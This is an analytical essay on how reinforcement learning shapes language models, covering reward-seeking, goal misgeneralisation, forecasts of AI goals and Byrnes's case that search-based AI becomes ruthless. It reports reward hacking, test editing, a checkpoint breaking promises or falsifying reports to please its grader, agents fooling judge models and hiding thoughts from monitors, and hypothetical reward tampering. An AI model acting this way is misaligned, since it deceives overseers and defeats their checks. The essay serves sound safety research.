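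Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the weight changes had nearly the highest possible rank, even though Schulman's experiments show that a rank-1 adapter can be enough. Much of the change is presumably an unneeded by-product of sampling.

Measuring what a model forgets is more informative than counting how many weights change. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model to pick up a can. They repeated the training with different settings to produce dozens of models, then tested these on unrelated tasks. At the same score on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning lost much less of their other abilities than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

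The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models' outputs on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well.

This example shows why reinforcement learning stays closer to the original model. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 30% of the time, a second correct solution 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Rewarding correctness can produce a model that gives the two solutions 75% and 25% of the time, with a KL divergence of $\log_2(1/0.4)$, or 1.3 bits, from the original. Fine-tuning on examples that always use the second solution produces a divergence of $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or 3.3 bits. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the policy gradient finds the closest policy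 that always succeeds.

However, this closeness depends on where the training text comes from, as the pass@k results did, and not on how few bits the reward carries. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while an algorithm that learned from other models' right and wrong answers behaved like ordinary fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning also forgot as little as that model did, although it had a signal from every token.

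### Why so few bits go so far

Reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps, even though a reward carries only a few bits of information. This puzzled Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who had at first accepted the argument that so few bits would make learning slow. In July 2026 he proposed that these bits are useful because they all concern success at the task. Next-token training provides far more information, but most of it concerns incidental details of the text, which are noise for the task and can drown out the useful part of the signal.

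This is plausible because DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 attempts per step, so ten steps supplied up to 5,120 bits, about 25 times what Morris's 13 parameters can hold. Millidge accepts that rewards could never teach a model language from nothing. He argues that reinforcement learning works when the base model is already only a few bits away from the desired behaviour, which is why developers first train on text that resembles the task. He also expects the gains to be narrow. Ord similarly predicts that models will improve greatly on the tasks companies train them for and gain fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere.

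Millidge's evidence also includes a weaker claim, that supervised training on a model's own successful attempts does worse than the policy gradient. If true, this would show that the objective makes the difference. But *RL in Name Only?* found little difference between the two methods when the supervised training also used wrong answers, and in Shenfeld's experiment on science questions, the difference was small even without wrong answers.

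In RLHF, reinforcement learning adds no information about people's preferences beyond the human comparisons used to train the reward model, no matter how many outputs it samples. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that if reward models and policies can represent the same functions, and if training finds the best solution, training with a reward model produces the same policy as training on the comparisons directly.

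Using a reward model still helped in the paper's experiments. Two language models learned to summarise posts from the same human comparisons with the same loss, Direct Preference Optimization. Each model was trained once directly on the comparisons and once using a reward model. In the second case, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the model trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o then judged the results against summaries written by people. The model with 1.4 billion weights won 49.7% of the time after direct training and 56.1% after training with the reward model. For the model with 2.8 billion weights, the figures were 54.9% and 60.8%.

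The proposed explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. A simple reward model can learn from fewer comparisons than a policy can, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that score well under such a reward model. The same information achieves more because it has fewer possibilities to rule out. The models were small and the judge was another model, but the result is a counterexample to the idea that a training stage can contribute only as much as the information it adds.

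### From few bits to little influence

According to the counting argument, each reward carries few bits, so rewards add little new information to the weights and therefore have little influence on what the model does. The adapter experiments support the first inference, at least for mathematics. The second fails if a few bits can choose between things the base model can already do. For example, a single bit could determine whether a model helps or obstructs a user, if it already knows how to do both.

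Byrnes illustrates his view with a made-up task in which imitation raises the chance of success from one in $10^{100}$, for random tokens, to one in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. The logarithm of the improvement is 322 bits for imitation and 10 bits for reinforcement learning. Starting from random tokens inflates the first figure, since many of the 322 bits go towards producing readable text. Byrnes stresses that the last 10 bits make a big practical difference.

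One critic of Byrnes's post argued that most of the information from pretraining is irrelevant to safety, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. The critic suggested that reinforcement learning might mainly change a model's goals, dispositions and general methods of reasoning, which could take very little information to specify and yet matter more than everything else. Byrnes replied that pretraining also supplies goal-like behaviour. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat, and once a model can use tools, the same prediction can lead it to act.

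The critic's best evidence is that very little information can have a large effect. Morris's 208-bit adapter raised a MATH500 score by ten points, and random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, raised another Qwen model's score by 21 points. These test scores refute the general rule that few bits mean little influence, but they don't show that reinforcement learning changes a model's goals.

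The pass@k results and Venhoff's hybrid models support Byrnes by suggesting that base models already have most of the reasoning steps that reinforcement learning brings out. He also points out that current models mostly reason in readable text. The reward usually depends only on the answer, so it does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, and we might expect a model that reinforcement learning had completely transformed to reason in gibberish. A commenter objected that readable reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, and that training could change how a model chooses its next step without changing its vocabulary. Byrnes accepts this and claims only that the transformation has not been total. None of this evidence shows which of a base model's goal-like habits survive the training.

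The critic also pointed out that nobody has a bound on how quickly reinforcement learning could wear away the good behaviour that earlier training produced. Byrnes agreed that he couldn't derive one from first principles. He thinks reinforcement learning has contributed comparatively little to today's models but has already caused obvious alignment problems, which he considers a bad sign as companies do more of it.

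## Whether a trained model pursues its reward

The policy gradient makes high-scoring outputs more common, and a model from a successful run scores well in training. A common argument about AI risk is that, because developers trained the model to maximise reward, it will aim at the reward itself and would choose it over the intended task if the two conflicted. But such a conflict may never have arisen in training, and we can't tell from the update rule what the model would do.

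### The argument from the update rule

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against this inference in 2022. He pointed out that reward in the policy gradient is a number that determines how the weights change. The network does not have to receive this number as an input, predict it or have any concept of it. The policy in the earlier example with two answers had only two weights and could not have represented reward, but it still improved after one GRPO step.

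Turner's example is an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, which were probably about rubbish, bins and how to move. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, but this would only make it press the button more often in future, and its training hasn't made it want that. If it already aims to clear up rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

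Turner argues that selection for high-reward policies doesn't show that a trained model pursues reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the rewarded object is also the only red one, training selects for policies that reach red objects. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people make that their main aim.

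Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm ends up with the policy that earns the most reward, but they assume, roughly, that the learner explores every action in every situation. Real agents never try most actions, and an agent that never tampers with its reward during training gets no reinforcement for tampering.

Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. He accepted that an agent whose program explicitly maximises expected reward would try to take control of its reward. He also expected intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, but he claimed it would not be their main motive.

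### Systems that do optimise reward

Some systems search for reward by design. AlphaZero's search favours moves with a high estimated chance of winning, with a bonus for those it has explored less. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. The complete system optimises the reward model's score, even if the language model inside it does not.

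A model-free algorithm can also produce a network that does something similar. The writer Gwern Branwen gave the example of a choice between two levers, where the left one pays out more often during training. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and it keeps doing so if someone swaps the levers after training. A recurrent network that receives the history of its rewards switches levers after a few failures, even though its weights no longer change.

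If the better lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, a failure on the lever that was better is four times as likely if the two have been swapped. Five failures in a row multiply the odds of a swap by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, which is just enough to outweigh prior odds of 1 to 1,000. The training algorithm doesn't contain this calculation, but it rewards a network for learning to do the equivalent.

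This objection is compatible with Turner's description of the update, but it refutes the further inference that a network can't optimise reward if its training algorithm has no component for doing so. The recurrent network needed information about its rewards as an input, and a training environment in which using that information increased its reward. A language-model agent that runs tests and reads the results has both.

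Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, analyse an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations and plans accordingly. Suppose people send it a large reward whenever they are satisfied with the state of the world. The agent might conclude that its goal is to bring about such states, or that its goal is to be sent the reward. The two always occur together in its data, so no observation can refute the second hypothesis, and an agent that adopts it has a reason to take control of how the reward is sent.

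Cohen and colleagues make this argument "given a few assumptions". They also conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, that conclusion depends on two assumptions, and Cohen asks whether researchers could design agents that avoid them.

The argument applies to agents that form hypotheses about their reward and plan based on them, which a policy-gradient network may or may not learn to do. The ambiguity in the data also affects other agents, and experiments with small networks show what can happen in practice.

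### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues used PPO to train agents on CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels automatically. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. They kept their skills in the new situation but pursued a different aim from the one that earned reward, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

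A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can collect it without seeking it. The replication suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

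A small change to the levels largely fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that agents generalised much better if just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. To see how little reward this involves, suppose that one policy always gets the coin, while another runs to the end and, on levels with a randomly placed coin, picks it up 55.5% of the time. If all the coins are at the end, both average 10 points. With 2% of them in random places, the runner's average falls to

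$$0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 5.55 = 9.91$$

A reward difference of less than 1% was apparently enough to change what the agents learned. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. The objective, update rule and source of reward were the same throughout, so no one could have predicted from the algorithm's description which agents would go for the coin.

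In another of Langosco's experiments, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 tests. Colour and shape had both predicted the reward perfectly during training, and the formula gives no reason to expect a preference for colour.

An agent can also come to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In one game, agents used keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though this only delayed their reward.

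It can be hard even to identify a single goal for such an agent. PPO trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location at the end of the level.

These experiments are several years old and used small networks that weren't trained on any text about reinforcement learning. They show that a correct reward does not guarantee that a network will learn the corresponding goal. But they can't show whether a language model would aim at reward itself, since nothing suggests that these agents had any concept of reward.

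### What the model already represents

When two features predict reward equally well in training, what the model learned earlier can determine which one it uses. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested this on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In one task, each prompt began with a film rating out of 10. PPO training rewarded the model for continuing with positive text if the rating was above 6 and with negative text otherwise. But the word "review" also appeared whenever the rating was high, so the model could get full reward by relying on that word and ignoring the number.

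The researchers varied the pair of features and measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each one from the model's internal representations. If no training example separated the two features, the model tended to rely on the one that was easier to detect. The researchers then added prompts in which the misleading feature appeared without the real one, and measured how many it took before such prompts stopped misleading the model. None were needed for the real feature that was easiest to detect. They had to make up 1% of the training data for another task, 5% for the film ratings, and 50% for a task that involved counting spaces.

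The extra examples often failed to teach the intended rule. The model still did badly on most tasks when given prompts with only the real feature, a case absent from training. Cruz and colleagues also tested only one pair of features at a time and left out runs that failed to learn the basic task. Still, the study suggests that anyone predicting what a model will learn from reinforcement learning should measure the base model as well as read the reward function.

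By 2025 Turner had withdrawn part of his original argument for a related reason. He had claimed that an agent would acquire its aims before it learned about reward, so thoughts about reward would come too late to be reinforced. But a language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If it already produces thoughts such as "the grader will check this" and these lead to high scores, the update strengthens them as it would any others.

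Turner says critics misread reports of reward hacking as evidence against him. A model that writes the expected test answers into its program, instead of solving the problem, has satisfied the task's specification in an unintended way. A model that overwrote the reward function to return a higher number would be pursuing the reward signal itself. Turner thinks nearly all the reward hacking seen so far is the first kind. In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards editing its own reward function, the model did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

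Turner has also said he would be proved wrong if ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that chooses a higher reward signal over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and that tries to influence the signal itself. He does not accept mentions of reward in a model's written reasoning as sufficient evidence. A model might use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or copy what it has read about how AI systems think.

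### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A more direct test is to change what a model believes its grader rewards and see whether its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI ran this test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

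Researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and transcripts, that treated a false claim as fact. One set of documents might describe an automatic grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones. They trained a second copy of the model on documents with these preferences reversed. Putting the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might then recognise the test and give the answer the evaluators seem to want.

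The documents had to describe two authorities with conflicting preferences. In early experiments, they described only one authority's preferences, and models assumed that the others shared them. A model that wrote code to suit the grader might therefore have been trying to please the user.

If $R_1$ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader supposedly wants it, and $R_2$ the rate when the grader wants the opposite, the measure of reward-seeking is

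$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 models, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions. Across 14 coding evaluations, models trained from later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders and a fictional European law. Their choices between other authorities changed little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more responsive to whatever they had read. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

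The method had a larger effect when the task involved honesty. In one such task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then turns out to need the tool to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader wants task completion | Promises broken if the grader wants honesty | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
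| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both cases the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leaders. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The late checkpoint's honesty seems to have depended largely on whether it expected honesty to score well.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, each to please a known authority. The method generally identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They also tested models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to edit the tests. On one feature of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and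 86 for the version that had learned to edit the tests. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the fine-tuning a good deal before the method worked reliably, and the checkpoints may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning leaves language models indifferent to what gets rewarded.

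These results do not meet Turner's conditions for proving him wrong. The model broke its promise to complete the coding task, and it didn't interfere with the reward signal. Højmark's definition also covers a model that pleases its grader for some other purpose, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. The increase even fits Turner's revised account, since pretraining had supplied the concept of a grader and reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning that used it. Anthropic reports some evidence for such a mechanism in Claude Fable 5. Suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader lowered its training reward.

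Reward-seeking may be harder to correct than the habit of running past coins. Putting a few coins in unusual places made running to the end score worse. But a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores well on any task, so training on more varied tasks doesn't penalize reward-seeking.

### Inferring objectives from behaviour

Another approach infers a model's training objectives from how its responses change during training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give a language model responses from successive checkpoints and ask it to describe the trend, for example towards longer answers. Their program keeps the description that best accounts for the reward, then repeats the process on the responses whose reward that description explains worst. The result is a short weighted list of objectives in plain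 English.

New models trained on these lists instead of the original reward consistently earned more than 90% of the original models' reward. In one case study, the reward model was supposed to favour helpfulness, but the method showed that training with it also made the model more willing to discuss illegal or unethical acts. The method reported a misaligned objective in 20 of 34 trials, while a simpler method that asked for all the objectives at once never did.

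This is useful for finding out what a reward function encourages, which its designers may not know. It is weaker evidence of what the model is trying to do. Chen and colleagues fit their list to the reward over the responses seen in training, so two models with the same responses would get the same list even if one pursued helpfulness and the other pursued its score. In CoinRun, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" would have fit the training record equally well.

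### Many drives behind one record

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, make this ambiguity central to their case. In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might have come to like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. They think it would most likely have a mixture of such drives, which together produce a red barn in training but could lead to something quite different once the AI is more intelligent or has more control over its surroundings.

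Yudkowsky and Soares draw a comparison with human evolution. Sperm and egg banks offer people a chance to have hundreds of offspring, yet few are eager to use them. In an informal online poll, about half of more than 1,500 people turned down an imaginary offer to spread their genes, for one dollar, as widely as if they had some 21,700 children. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against taking the poll too seriously, as some people may have refused because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

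The coin and maze experiments support the claim that a training record fits several goals. This doesn't show that the learned goal will be far from the intended one, because the intended goal fits the record too. Cruz's results suggest that a feature has an advantage if the model can already represent it easily, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares need an argument beyond the record's ambiguity to show that drives unlike human ones are more likely.

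In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) tried to narrow the possibilities by describing one training process in detail. The forecast accompanies *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, and concerns a fictional system called Agent-3. Agent-3 starts as a language model, then trains on video games, mathematics, programming and computer use, along with records of real AI research. Almost all of the scoring is automatic, since some tasks have clear checks and AI systems evaluate the others. A small part of the training uses the Spec, a document that sets out how the system should behave.

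Kokotajlo and two co-authors, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, each estimated how likely a given kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can do so at once, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Spec says | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
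| Reward or a high score | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that went along with reward, or were useful for getting it | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The main argument that a trained model will pursue reward is that any other goal will sometimes lower its score in training. If Agent-3 is honest when a lie would score higher, the update makes it a little less honest. Only a system whose goal is its score avoids such conflicts. Kokotajlo lists several replies. These conflicts may be too rare to matter in a limited number of training steps, and most people do not become obsessed with their own reinforcement. Developers could also test for a reward-seeker by offering a high score for something the Spec clearly forbids.

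The "something else" row includes ideas absorbed from pretraining, such as science-fiction stereotypes of how powerful AI behaves, and conclusions the system reaches by thinking about ethics. All three forecasters also gave at least 80% to a compromise in which Agent-3 pursues different goals in different circumstances. For example, it might follow the Spec whenever the Spec is explicit and otherwise do whatever scores well.

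Agent-3's description covers the training data, the feedback and the system's abilities, far more than an algorithm description does. Even so, none of the six kinds of goal was ruled out, and two people who had worked on the same scenario differed by a factor of ten on how likely the system was to pursue reward.

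## Whether reinforcement learning and planning produce ruthless agents

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland worked from a detailed training history and still disagreed about what Agent-3 would want. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera, makes a more confident forecast from much less information. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that unless someone invents new techniques to prevent it, a superhuman AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and planning will lie, cheat and steal whenever this serves its ends, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies. He doesn't claim to know what such an agent would want, but he thinks one that wanted a mixture of office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips, because neither would care about people.

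Byrnes's argument concerns an AI that could found an innovative company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science. Random actions would essentially never achieve such things, so something must explain how the AI finds the right actions. Byrnes sees only two explanations that could work at that level: either the AI imitates skilled people, or it searches for actions that bring about some objective. A search accepts any action that scores well, whatever else the action does, and nobody knows how to write an objective that would still lead to good results under a very powerful search. Byrnes concludes that an agent that gets its abilities from search will be indifferent to people unless its designers find a way to prevent this.

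Byrnes mainly has in mind an AI that resembles his picture of the human brain, which combines reinforcement learning with planning that uses a learned model of the world. He counts research groups led by David Silver, Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun among those trying to build AI on reinforcement learning or search. He therefore considers LeCun's alternative to autoregressive language models more dangerous than the models it would replace.

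The argument mostly does not apply to today's language models. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), Byrnes says that they get most of their abilities from human text and so tend to behave, and misbehave, as people do. His example is Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, Sydney. He says it was trained without reinforcement learning and misbehaved in a recognisably human way, without relentlessly pursuing a goal. A commenter replied that pretraining text is extremely varied and includes the writings of sociopaths, so reinforcement learning could assemble something very strange from it. Byrnes called this a reasonable position.

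He doesn't expect the exemption to last. If language models continue to rely on imitation, he thinks they will never reach superintelligence, and some other method based on search will. If language models do reach it, he thinks it will be because developers made them rely on search. He considers the first outcome more likely, but he predicts ruthlessness in both cases.

### Whether imitation and search are the only options

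One commenter asked for the argument that there are only two explanations. Byrnes answered that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doubts that it leads to superintelligence. He added that if another promising approach existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. His answer draws on knowledge of the field, but it doesn't rule out a third method.

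The commenter suggested that a language model could think about a problem at length, write up its best conclusions and train on them. Byrnes expects mistakes to get into the training data, so that each round makes the model more confident in them and builds on them. LeCun made the same kind of argument about compounding errors, and it failed because models learned to correct themselves. If the model could check its conclusions with experiments or a proof checker, mistakes need not accumulate here either.

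Byrnes answers this with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world, and the box is opened after the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to modern science without anyone giving them training data. To make comparable progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that it would have to test ideas by their results, which is in effect an objective. He also thinks the models would have to keep updating their weights, because they handle large amounts of unfamiliar, interconnected material badly when it is only in their input. Over the centuries, training on what passes the test would dilute the influence of human text.

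The rate of dilution depends on what else goes into the training. Suppose a model starts with 15 trillion tokens of human text and adds a trillion tokens of its own each year. Human text makes up half the total after 15 years and 5% after 285. Another commenter proposed training the model on good character throughout. If that made up 5% of each year's data, its share of the total would approach 5% instead of falling towards zero. The commenter also pointed out that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. Neither calculation shows how the model would behave, since the share of training data is a poor guide to influence.

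Victor Levoso, another commenter, objected that people invent things, so a perfect imitator of people would too. He argued that if language models can't, they are imitating people badly, and this doesn't show a limit of imitation itself. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying category theory (a branch of abstract mathematics), but can't imitate how the person changes during that month. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet.

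Levoso wondered whether people who could remember only the last hour might still invent things by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes thinks they could not. He imagines a series of competent adults who have never seen linear algebra, each working for an hour and then passing notes to the next. Concepts such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors take much longer than an hour to absorb, so no one would get far enough to add anything.

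This part of the argument rests on intuition about what language models can't do, and earlier claims of that kind have a poor record. The models' recent results on open problems in mathematics go beyond copying, though Byrnes can fairly say that none amounts to a new field. If he is wrong about these limits, a model could become extremely capable while keeping much of its human-like behaviour. Levoso thinks developers could probably build such a model with language models, reinforcement learning and perhaps some change to memory, but would be likely to make their models ruthless by accident.

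### What search does to an objective

Byrnes argues that search turns modest aims into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to maximise the probability that the human is happy, and forcibly drugging the person might do that best. "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", because a reward function can penalise only detected lies.

For example, suppose that a successful lie earns an agent one extra point and that the penalty for getting caught is ten points. If the agent keeps the extra point either way, and $p$ is the probability of getting caught, lying changes its expected reward by

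$$1 - 10p$$

Lying increases expected reward whenever $p$ is below 10%. A penalty of 100 points lowers the threshold to 1%, but no finite penalty deters a lie that nobody will ever detect. The best policy for this reward is to lie only when $p$ is below the threshold, and an agent that can estimate $p$ accurately can follow it.

A commenter replied that an agent that looks for chances to cheat might score worse than one that follows the rules, if such chances are rare and the penalties heavy. The commenter added that keeping up two versions of events takes effort. Byrnes answered that people easily keep two versions in mind when they discuss a television plot and then its actors, and that most people find lying tiring for emotional reasons. The late o3 checkpoint that Højmark and colleagues tested behaved more as Byrnes would predict, since it kept or broke its promises depending largely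 on what it believed the grader wanted.

Turner's argument that trained agents need not pursue their reward is another objection. Byrnes accepts that reinforcement learning and planning don't produce perfect maximisers. He replies that an agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences and want something other than its reward, and still not care about people. He is also not reassured by the possibility that an agent might have no real goals. Developers want AI that carries out long projects, so he expects them to treat a lack of goals as a defect and keep working until they fix it.

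This reply gives no reason why concern for people couldn't develop in training. An agent might happen to act kindly, earn reward for it and become kinder. Byrnes expects instead that if a supervisor's smile triggers the reward, the agent will come to want smiles, because a smile is an easy concept to learn, comes immediately before the reward and always accompanies it.

The experiments with small models support the general principle but give less support to the conclusion. Cruz and colleagues found that a model tends to rely on whichever feature it already represents most clearly. An agent that starts from random weights has no concept of kindness, so a smile would have a large advantage, but that advantage might be small or absent in a language model, which has read a great deal about kindness. A small change to the training levels also changed what the CoinRun agents pursued. Byrnes expects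 advanced AI to plan, and he says that Turner and others who share Turner's view mostly discuss policy gradients without planning. That may explain part of the disagreement, but planning doesn't determine which goal an agent plans for.

### Whether anyone can write a safe objective

A reward function is code, and the agent's training depends on what that code computes, not on what its author intended. Byrnes suggests testing any proposed reward function by putting the words "ruthlessly maximize" in front of it. If an agent is rewarded each time a supervisor presses an "approve" button, ruthlessly maximising that reward might mean kidnapping the supervisor's children to keep the supervisor pressing it, even though the reward sounds as if it would encourage helpfulness. Other proposals, such as rewarding virtue or human flourishing, are too vague to criticise because nobody has turned them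 into code.

The most practical proposal is to use a trained model as the judge. It could apply ideas such as honesty that nobody can define in a program, and developers already use models to grade other models. But a search for the judge's highest score tends to find cases unlike those the judge was trained on. When researchers searched for the images that an image classifier scored highest, they got bizarre patterns instead of good pictures. Byrnes also cites a 2022 experiment with KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent played Go poorly in general but had learned to trick KataGo into serious blunders.

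Several readers thought a better judge could solve this. One argued that catching a cheat is easier than getting away with cheating, especially if the judge sees everything the agent does and can read some of its internal states. Another suggested making the judge so capable that only a more capable agent could fool it. Byrnes replied that KataGo's opponent was a much weaker player, so general ability doesn't guarantee protection against such tricks. He also expects an advanced agent to invent concepts its judge has never encountered. The judge would be like a language model trained only on text from before 1930 that has to assess the ethics of social-media accounts, with explanations supplied by whoever runs them. He thinks an agent trained against readings of its internal states would learn to hide its thoughts.

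The Go result shows that a very strong system can have a serious blind spot, which is a good reason not to trust a judge merely because it is capable. It doesn't show that every judge has a blind spot that an agent will find during training. Developers could retrain the judge after each failure if they noticed it in time. They could also penalise actions unlike any the judge has seen, but this would discourage the original ideas that are the main reason to build such an agent. Byrnes therefore expects developers to relax the penalty.

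### People as a counterexample

Byrnes thinks that people also choose their actions by reinforcement learning and planning, and that most people are not ruthless. He concludes that a safe design probably exists, which is why he calls building AI this way terrifying but does not call it certain to end in disaster.

His explanation is that human reward depends partly on what a person is thinking. A behaviour-based reward function, which he calls "behaviorist", uses only what the agent does and what happens as a result, which an outside observer could in principle record. Imagining a friend's pain can be unpleasant even if the friend never finds out what caused it, so a person can feel bad about a lie that nobody will detect. The reward in the numerical example above couldn't penalise such a lie.

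Byrnes illustrates this with a retired nurse who is alone with her dying daughter in a house cut off by a blizzard. Nobody will ever know whether she comforts her daughter, does the dishes or torments her out of curiosity. He predicts that more than 90% of people in her position would comfort the daughter. The figure is a guess, but few readers would dispute that most people would comfort her with no prospect of an outside reward.

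Some more hopeful commenters argue that evolution made people kind because other people were good at recognising false friends, so similar pressure might make AI systems kind too. Byrnes replies that evolution selected the reward function itself by trying variations over a vast number of lives, whereas AI researchers write theirs by hand and can test only a few versions in large training runs. He cites an estimate that evolution used about as much computation as training GPT-5 from scratch a quadrillion times.

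Byrnes also doubts that the selection pressure would favour real kindness. He argues that a ruthless person whose only aim was to have many grandchildren could copy any kind act that helped and skip the rest, and so ought to do at least as well as a kind person. He thinks evolution still produced love and friendship because it had no way to build such an abstract aim into the brain, and because people plan too poorly to make full use of one. He expects neither limitation to apply to an advanced AI. The commenter who raised the objection answered that faking commitment is hard when others look closely, and that developers can inspect an AI far more thoroughly than people can inspect each other. They disagree mostly about whether inspection methods will improve as fast as the agents do.

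The human example limits how much one can predict from the kind of algorithm. If Byrnes is right about the brain, the same combination of learning and planning produces both ruthless and considerate agents, depending on the reward function. A complete description of the algorithm includes the source of the reward, so it might still support a forecast, but the label "reinforcement learning and planning" would not be enough. Byrnes also concedes that kindness might require growing up with a human body in a human community. In that case even the complete description would be insufficient, because it leaves out the environment, which is part of the training recipe.

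### The catalogue of reward hacking

Byrnes cites as evidence the experience of people who built such systems in the 2010s, before language models became dominant. Victoria Krakovna maintains a long list of published cases in which a system met its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend.

Lehman and colleagues described one of them in 2018. A graduate student wanted a program that could play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, and used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes variations of the programs that score best. The algorithm produced a player that made moves extremely far from the rest of the game. Opponents that tried to represent such a large board ran out of memory and crashed, and the player won by default. If an opponent stores the board as a grid, for example, a move a million squares away along both axes requires a trillion cells, or a terabyte of memory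 at one byte per cell.

The student's objective counted wins, and a win by default counted as much as any other. A harmless-sounding objective can thus reward a harmful method, such as disabling the opponent. The algorithm only had to try distant moves and keep the programs that won, which required no malice or understanding.

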